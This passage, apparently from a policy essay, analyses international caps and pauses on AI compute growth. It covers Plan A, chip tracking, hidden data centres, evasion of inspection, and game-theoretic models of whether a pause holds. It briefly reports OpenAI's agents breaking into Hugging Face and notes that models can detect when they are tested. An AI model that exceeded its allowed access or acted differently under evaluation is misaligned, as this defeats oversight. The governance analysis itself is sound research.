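Growth also provides something to bargain with. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, reports that the people who proposed Plan A sympathize with a full shutdown but fear it would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. They also want expert-level AI systems to help solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would solve it in a decade, but thinks a billion fast and honest AI researchers might do so in a few years. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, expects people working with such systems to converge on wrong answers and continue anyway. If he is right, the extra time under Plan A would mostly produce false confidence, though he thinks it might also produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

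Uncertainty favours a halt over a growth cap, because a cap sets dates for reaching new levels of ability before anyone can say which level is dangerous. The 0.2 OOM ceiling permits a model the size of Grok 4 in 2035 whether or not alignment research has advanced by then. Plan A includes a later pause to address this, but somebody has to recognise when to begin it.

Letting hardware grow under a deal also makes a breakdown of the deal worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal failed, the race that followed would be much faster than if there had never been a deal, because of the hardware built in the meantime. Forethought adds that this matters little to someone who already thinks extinction is 99 percent likely, but a great deal to someone who puts it at 10 percent. Kokotajlo expects the racers to have perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute than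 before. If hardware output quadrupled every year, it would rise a hundredfold in just over three years and a millionfold in ten.

Plan A would destroy the new hardware if the deal fails, using kill switches held by the rival or data centres sited in third countries. Allowing growth is only as safe as this promise to destroy the hardware. A commenter on the plan would go further and dismantle the chip factories and their equipment at the start, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years. This is the equivalent of scrapping ships instead of promising not to build new ones. MIRI's draft would track new chips but let factories keep making them, so hardware could pile up under its halt as well.

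## Verifying a limit on AI growth

To check a limit on AI growth, inspectors might have to measure how many AI chips factories make, where the chips end up, how many operations each training run uses, and how fast training methods improve. These get harder to measure in roughly that order, because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, while a better training method may be short enough to write on one page.

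### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to count. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival at a registered data centre. The agreement would normally forbid sales to anyone other than registered data centres and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips at present, though smugglers could still divert finished chips on the way to a data centre.

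Much of this verification is ordinary regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares it to American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and admit inspectors. In January 2026, when the American government allowed certain chip sales to China, it adopted some similar rules, including identity checks on customers and independent tests of the chips' performance.

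Chips sold before an agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has linked only 15 percent of the chips to specific data centres, although it looked only for large data centres.

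Governments would have to declare their existing data centres when they joined an agreement. Inspectors would visit each one, count the chips, and set up cameras to show that no chips left. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive.

A newer and less invasive method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method needs either newly made chips or second processors added alongside the millions of chips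 already sold.

### Finding hidden data centres

A government can leave a data centre out of its declarations, but satellites can find large ones by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

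Electricity records are of limited help in identifying AI data centres, because many other sites use a lot of power. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, as do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

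How much this matters depends on the size of the training runs the agreement forbids. MIRI's draft agreement sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests 10²⁵, and two other proposals use 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each ceiling if its H100s ran at 40 percent of full speed.

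| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Current methods could probably detect a secret project that needed 10²⁷ operations before it was finished. They could not reliably enforce MIRI's lower ceiling, because 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. Violations of the Washington treaty were easier to detect, because a navy needed three years to build a battleship and had to build it in plain view.

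Inspectors would also have to rely on human sources. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and rewards modelled on those of a US financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

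### Checking the work inside

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the data centre keeps a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors choose some of the jobs and rerun parts of them in a facility that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. The operator then has to show that the chips' unexplained time was too short for a forbidden training run.

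That last step must be very accurate. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of those operations, the remaining 1 percent would be 13 times MIRI's ceiling.

A physical limit may be easier to check. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires little. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely within the group but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could then still answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

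Developers could respond by splitting a training run among many sites, and better methods for doing so would make both the accounting and the slow connections less effective. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

Few of these tools are ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most of them needed years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a rival who defeated one would still face the others, but many of the technologies involved had not yet been built or stress-tested. Testing has since begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes racks of H100s fitted with monitoring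 devices, and a government-funded team that tries to defeat the devices and publishes its failures and successes.

### The baseline

A limit on growth needs an agreed starting figure as well as repeated counts. If a country hides an extra 10 percent of compute when the count begins, a rival growing at the permitted pace of g OOMs a year needs log₁₀(1.1)/g years to reach the cheat's starting level. The table gives the results for larger hidden amounts.

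| Hidden extra compute | Cap of 0.2 OOMs a year | Fourfold growth a year | Complete freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.5 months | 25 days | Never |
| 50 percent | 11 months | 3.5 months | Never |
| 100 percent | 18 months | 6 months | Never |

A rival can never lawfully make up for the cheat's hidden chips under a freeze, but under a growth cap, whether the cheat's advantage lasts depends on whether the hidden stock can grow too. If the cheat can secretly add chips at the permitted rate, its lead stays at 2.5 months indefinitely. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock stays the same size and its share of the world's total shrinks. The million chips now unaccounted for are about 5 percent of that total. If the total quadrupled each year, they would be 0.3 percent of it after two years.

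A country can also gain by declaring more than it has. If a country with 100 units declares 110, a percentage cap lets it build a tenth more than it should every year, and after tenfold growth it may lawfully hold 1,100 units instead of 1,000. The Soviet Union gained something similar in 1979, when the "present rate" it promised for the Backfire bomber was well above what it had built the previous year. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that declared chips exist, as well as look for undeclared ones.

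Errors in later counts also matter. If each count can be wrong by 5 percent in either direction, true growth of 58 percent in a year could appear to be between 43 and 75 percent. Over five years, the same errors would leave a range of 55 to 62 percent a year, but by then a violation might have become decisive. Counting every month wouldn't solve this, because 58 percent a year is only 3.9 percent a month, less than the error in a single count. Factory records would help, since they show additions directly.

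### Why capping compute doesn't cap capability

Even a perfect count of operations would leave out much of AI's progress. **Algorithmic efficiency** is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and **effective compute** is training compute multiplied by that efficiency. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow if efficiency rose by a factor of 3, 6 or 60 each year.

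| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training compute grows 3.5 times, as since GPT-4 | Capped at 0.2 OOMs (1.58 times) | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10.5 times | 4.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 times | 21 times | 9.5 times | 6 times |
| 60 times | 210 times | 95 times | 60 times |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the cap slows the growth of effective compute by about a third if efficiency triples every year, by a quarter if it rises sixfold, and by 15 percent if it rises sixtyfold. These figures may understate the cap's effect because they assume that efficiency would improve just as fast with less compute. Researchers need chips for experiments, and Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several major innovations depends on the scale of training. How much a shortage of compute would slow research is still disputed.

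The 0.2 OOM proposal counts better methods against the ceiling, so an inspector would have to know how much methods had improved. Developers would have to cut their actual training compute by 47 percent if efficiency had tripled in a year, and by 97 percent if it had risen sixtyfold. Two governments that relied on different estimates could each honestly accuse the other of cheating.

#### Restricting or publishing research

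MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban, including interviews with researchers, resident auditors like those at American nuclear power stations, and AI programs that review a company's code. His best evidence that checking the ban would be difficult is that developers used fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing for about half of the innovations behind two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and inspectors could not find every cluster of that size.

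Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret researcher would eventually want a big cluster. Inspectors could examine the code of every training run on monitored chips and stop any that used an unfamiliar method. This would not prevent researchers from discovering new methods, but it would keep those methods off the largest machines. There are also few researchers to watch, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate would hardly apply once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need chips but no experts.

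Plan A would have companies publish their methods. Inspectors could then compare the code they examine with a public record, and both sides could estimate efficiency from the same evidence. But publication would also spread each improvement to anyone with hidden chips, and nobody can prove that a government has published everything it knows.

#### Lowering the ceiling

A ceiling on training compute could fall as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it regularly, much as the European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI law without a full parliamentary vote. The panel could measure how much compute models need to reach a known level of performance, and lower the ceiling when that amount falls.

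Lowering the ceiling on training compute as efficiency improves works in principle until the ceiling falls below what inspectors can detect. Today 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three days. If efficiency triples every year, 100 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time after about four years. If it improves sixfold a year, this would take two and a half years, and at sixtyfold, just over one. Inspectors would then have to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container.

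#### Capping what a model can do

Under a cap on benchmark gains, which a LessWrong reader suggested, inspectors would discover a breach only after the model existed. Test results would still help them check the other limits, since they would have reason to investigate a model that improved more than its declared training could explain. But tests can't establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Inspectors also can't test a model that a government keeps secret.

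A compute cap also has to cover improvements made after the main training run. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, so MIRI's draft limits this to 10²³ operations. They can also let a model work longer on each problem when people use it. Neither a cap on training nor connections slow enough to prevent large training runs would stop this. If longer running times could make a permitted model dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well. That is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

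### The cost of waiting

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new approaches that need less compute, and the creation, public release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates the spread of chips to many small owners as the next hardest to reverse, because a later government would have to find them all.

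Building a dangerous model is hard to reverse because nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to convince its rivals that it had. Once a dangerous model exists, the parties to an agreement would need to monitor every cluster able to run it, not just those able to train one.

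Barnett recommends steps that don't commit anyone to a halt, such as requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries, and having small customers rent chips instead of buying them. Like Scher, he works at MIRI, which wants a halt. He concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He gives less weight to some benefits of delay, which gives engineers time to develop monitoring devices and lets old chips without location checks wear out. These benefits help with hardware, but not with taking back a published algorithm or a released model.

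### How much a rival can afford to show

Monitoring that reassures a rival may also help it win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. For the deal to hold, monitoring must catch cheating often enough that it doesn't pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work if it doesn't succeed, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being punished, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 5, G is 10 and k is 0.5. If secret work has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, monitoring needs only a 12 percent chance of catching it. If faster breakout raises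 the chance of success to 40 percent, monitoring needs a 49 percent chance.

Closer inspection can reveal where a state is weak. If it reveals too much, the watching state gains more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal, so the other state won't let the inspectors in. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely accept. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring didn't expose weaknesses, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the states could increase monitoring until it deterred cheating.

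Coe and Vaynman find the problem in several periods. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because the sites they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, a difference Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. That last case is less convincing, since the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by 1972 and had less to lose from a freeze.

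AI has both of the features that, in their account, make the trade-off severe. Its military and civilian uses look alike, and a data centre holds other secrets, including the models themselves, unpublished methods, customers' data and perhaps military work. Counting chips exposes little of this, while checking training runs and research exposes a great deal. Governments should therefore find a cap on hardware growth easier to accept than a limit on training, if they trust the cap to be enough.

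#### Technical replies

The INF treaty of 1987, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, may offer one way to verify a limit without exposing too many secrets. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere, but American officials then realised that they couldn't accept this themselves. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, which included using a sensor at a Soviet missile factory to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

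Engineers are trying to build tools to verify limits on AI computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records the time and a short code, called a hash, for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The code doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would change the code. If inspectors later ask about a period, the operator has to show that its declared jobs produce matching codes. Other designs attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip, or use an AI reviewer that reads private code and reports only violations. Scher notes that both sides would need to know that the reviewer was competent and nobody had tricked it.

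None of these devices can find undeclared chips. To find them, inspectors may have to enter military bases, and even a government that has none there must prove it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a system is not "trustless", because each side must still trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who interpret the results. He also reports that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspections, protection against leaks and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

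More research could ease the trade-off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that early work would reduce the cost and security risks of a later agreement. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes and shared test facilities. Governments that wanted an agreement before those tools were ready could still station inspectors inside data centres or have them confirm that the chips were switched off. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, but Coe and Vaynman would expect a wary government to refuse this kind of monitoring.

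## Whether governments would agree to a limit on AI growth and keep it

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments limits how fast either country may add compute or improve its models.

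Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made these agreements in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. They also agreed on the channel for alerts, described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

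Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, though his stated aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports. Shared testing methods could eventually give both governments a common measure of capability, which some kinds of limit would need, but exchanging methods doesn't oblige either government to act on the results.

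In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent then told an interviewer that both leaders wanted a human involved in launching any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

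Trump went a little further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. They could be anything from a testing standard to a ceiling on training runs. A cap on hardware looks unlikely, since Trump promised more data centres in the United States during the same appearance.

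### Racing and pacing

American officials give two reasons for keeping the lead in AI. Trump has long held that regulation would slow American companies and help China win the race. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers already use against computer systems. Both are strong reasons for America not to slow down alone, since it would lose its lead. They are weaker reasons to reject a mutual limit that preserves the gap, unless China would cheat.

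Forethought also worries that Plan A would strengthen China's position even if China complied. China would nearly catch up in compute, and the publication rule would give it America's methods. If the deal then failed, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed, and Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably end in a single global dictator. It still judges that Plan A lowers the danger from AI itself by more than it raises the danger from a Chinese victory.

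The argument for pacing is that both countries lose if the race ends in catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, Gan (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both race. A mutual pause of 12 months lowers it to 27 percent, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent, if safety research continues during the pause. The starting figures are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, so these are not forecasts. The result also assumes that the first country to reach the end of the period removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

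Gan also finds that a leader can show some restraint alone without being overtaken. In his model, a follower makes 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to pick up, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk to 29 percent, almost as much as a mutual pause, but leaves the leader with no lead.

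#### Companies that paused by themselves

Companies face the same choice, and several slowed down briefly in 2026. In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This condition resembles the one Gan sets for a leading country.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards,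 according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that a company can stop quickly and survive a delay of a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about whether competitors would keep to a common limit, because each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and had problems of its own to fix. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also delayed a model for safety reasons, but implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

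### Dividing the allowance

Two governments that wanted to cap compute would still have to decide how much each could add. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that the United States holds 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal and China holds 8 percent. The table starts from those shares and shows the result of five years of growth under three rules, if both countries built as much as they were allowed. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a rule based on population would let it add about four times as much compute.

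| Rule | United States | China | China as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Each may grow 58 percent a year | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Each may add 10 units a year | 130 | 58 | 45% |
| Equal additions per person (10 and 40 units a year) | 130 | 208 | 160% |

The percentage cap would fix China at a tenth of American compute, a much lower ratio than the 60 percent of American tonnage that the Japanese navy resented. China could object that a neutral rule makes its inferiority permanent, as Pakistan does about a ban on new fissile material. The population rule would let China overtake the United States in less than two and a half years, which no American president is likely to accept. Equal additions fall between the two, but would still end with China at nearly half the American total.

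Plan A would change the shares gradually. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. China's compute would rise from 10 percent of the American total to 57 percent. If American compute grew by 58 percent a year over the ten years to 2040, China's would have to grow by almost 90 percent a year. Like the staggered schedule for American cruisers agreed in 1930, this would postpone a ratio that one side dislikes and give that side a reason to leave the agreement before the ratio takes effect.

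An agreement that covered more than compute might be easier to balance. The AI Futures Project's Plan A also caps robots, and a critic of the plan points out that China leads in making both industrial and humanoid robots. A percentage cap would therefore protect the American lead in chips and the Chinese lead in robots. The two sides would have to agree on a definition of a robot, which may be as hard as defining a cruiser was in the naval treaties.

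The same critic doubts that China would want a deal at all. He puts the American lead at about eight months, and thinks a rising country would need very strong reasons to accept such intrusive inspections. One of the plan's authors replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. This is plausible, but the two countries would still disagree over whether the limit should preserve the leader's advantage or let the other catch up.

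#### Export controls

The United States already limits China's supply of compute without China's consent. The most advanced American chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. He says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own, and that its chipmakers are probably many years behind.

On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

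Export controls work like a rate cap on China alone, limiting what it can add each year while the United States builds as much as it likes. They could help or hinder negotiations. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange for inspections, giving China something it can't easily get otherwise. But if the controls stayed in force under a percentage cap, China might be unable to use even its small allowance and would have little reason to sign.

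Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This would turn the ban into a fixed delay, which negotiators could write into a treaty. He has also said that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". If the controls lead China to build a separate chip industry, inspectors who track chips from the factory will need access to Chinese plants too.

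### How long a mutual pause could last

Even if the two governments agreed on the ratio, each would still have to prefer keeping the deal to breaking it. Gan asks how long that would remain true when a leader and a follower both stop improving their models but continue safety research. Their compute still doubles every six months, which matches Plan A's fourfold annual cap.

#### The shrinking window

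If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. The time available depends on how fast the follower can close the gap. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap in capability, a is what the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. More compute speeds up the follower's own research, which raises a and shortens T. Gan calculates that, if compute grows, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months, one that cheats after one year would take 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years would take 5.7 months.

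During the pause, both countries keep the same models, so an observer who compared them would see no shift in power. But their latent capacity grows. This is a hidden form of the commitment problem, because the pause becomes steadily more dangerous to trust even though it looks stable.

#### The four payoffs

Gan gives each country the same four payoffs, which depend on what it does and what its rival does.

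| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, he values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out, advancing while the other pauses, and gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and breaking out is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that does it.

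Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. Monitoring can change this because a country caught cheating in time gets a race worth 1.0 instead of a victory worth 3.2. The threat to resume racing is also believable with these numbers, since the betrayed country gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

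#### When monitoring is worth its cost

Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a secret programme, in findings per month, and w the response window. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, m has to be large enough that the gamble is worth no more than compliance. But monitoring costs each country an amount η for each unit of m, and neither will pay more than it gains from having a deal instead of a race. With C for the value of a mutual pause, B for a successful breakout and R for a race, a voluntary deal is possible only if

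(1/w) × ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] ≤ (C − R)/η

The left side is the monitoring needed, and the right side is the most that either country will pay for. Gan sets η at 27. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, and 1.5/27 is 0.056, so w must be at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed | Value of the deal after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
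| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The deal is worth keeping only until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would be worth keeping until month 31.8, after which Gan's 36-month pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, no deal would be possible even at the start.

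Other changes also move the date:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which a deal is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

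In the last row, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. Plan A raises China's share of compute partly to make the deal fair, but in this model a more equal division requires much closer monitoring. Halving the follower's growth in research capacity, which export controls might do, would lengthen its initial catch-up time by only 1.3 months. Halving what it learns from the leader would add 2.9 months, but Plan A's publication rule would increase what it learns.

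Deterrence is also weaker than it may sound. At the start of the pause, the monitoring that deters cheating would catch it within the window only 32 percent of the time. That is enough to make a rational government indifferent between cheating and complying, since the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. But a government that misjudged its interests and cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To bring that chance below 10 percent, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for.

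#### What the numbers rest on

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival, control and the cost of monitoring. He fixes the leader's window to break out at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date moves up from month 18.9 to month 12.4. His cost of monitoring covers only money and effort, and excludes the danger that inspections expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think often prevents agreement.

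What counts as a decisive breakout matters even more. Gan counts a breakout as decisive when the follower overtakes the leader's paused models. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause still loses the race, because the leader resumes on schedule and finishes first. Cheating therefore gives the follower a decisive gain only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or a weapons programme.

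The payoffs also assume lower risks than the scenario they accompany. When Gan puts the scenario's 80 percent chance of catastrophe into the game, a country that discovers cheating would wait rather than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the deal is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even with favourable numbers, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so governments could fail to cooperate even when a workable deal exists.

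The exact dates therefore deserve little weight. The shrinking of the window is better supported, because it appears in every variant that has a window and the growth of compute clearly explains it.

#### Capping compute as well

Gan does not model a cap on compute, but his equations give a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose the pause is long, both countries' compute grows by only 0.2 OOMs a year from its start, and his other inputs are unchanged. The follower's catch-up time would start at nearly 14 months and would not fall to 6.9 months until about month 65. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months. Even if the leader's window also shrank, the 0.2 OOM cap would move the limit from month 12.4 to about month 44.

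The model's best argument for limiting a rate is that a pause in capability alone lets the means of breaking it accumulate, and slowing that accumulation gives governments several more years. The benefit could vanish if the extra limit doubled the cost of monitoring, because the window needed would then rise to 13.8 months, longer than the leader's. Such an increase seems unlikely, since inspectors would have to count chips to verify the pause anyway.

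A compute cap would also give up the benefits that supporters of Plan A expect from abundant hardware, such as faster alignment research. Gan's model leaves these out, because safety research in the model does not speed up as total compute grows. The cap is worthwhile only if the months of warning it saves are worth more than those benefits.

### If the agreement broke down

Forethought warns, for similar reasons, that Plan A's hardware would speed up any later race. Plan A would pause the feedback loop of AI-run research around 2030 while compute grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the loop about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal failed in 2033, the loop would run 25 times faster than if there had never been a deal, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times faster. A change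 that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Unused methods would add to the problem, because companies would publish discoveries that governments then forbade anyone to use, and a cheat could adopt all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start a race. A government that feared one of them might start within a week would be tempted to start first.

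By the same rule of thumb, a cap of 0.2 OOMs a year would leave the loop only about 2.6 times faster in 2033. This is the overhang problem that AI Impacts looked for in older technologies. The naval comparison is less reassuring here because a country that left Plan A would already have the chips installed, whereas one that left the Washington treaty needed three years to turn its shipyards' capacity into a battleship.

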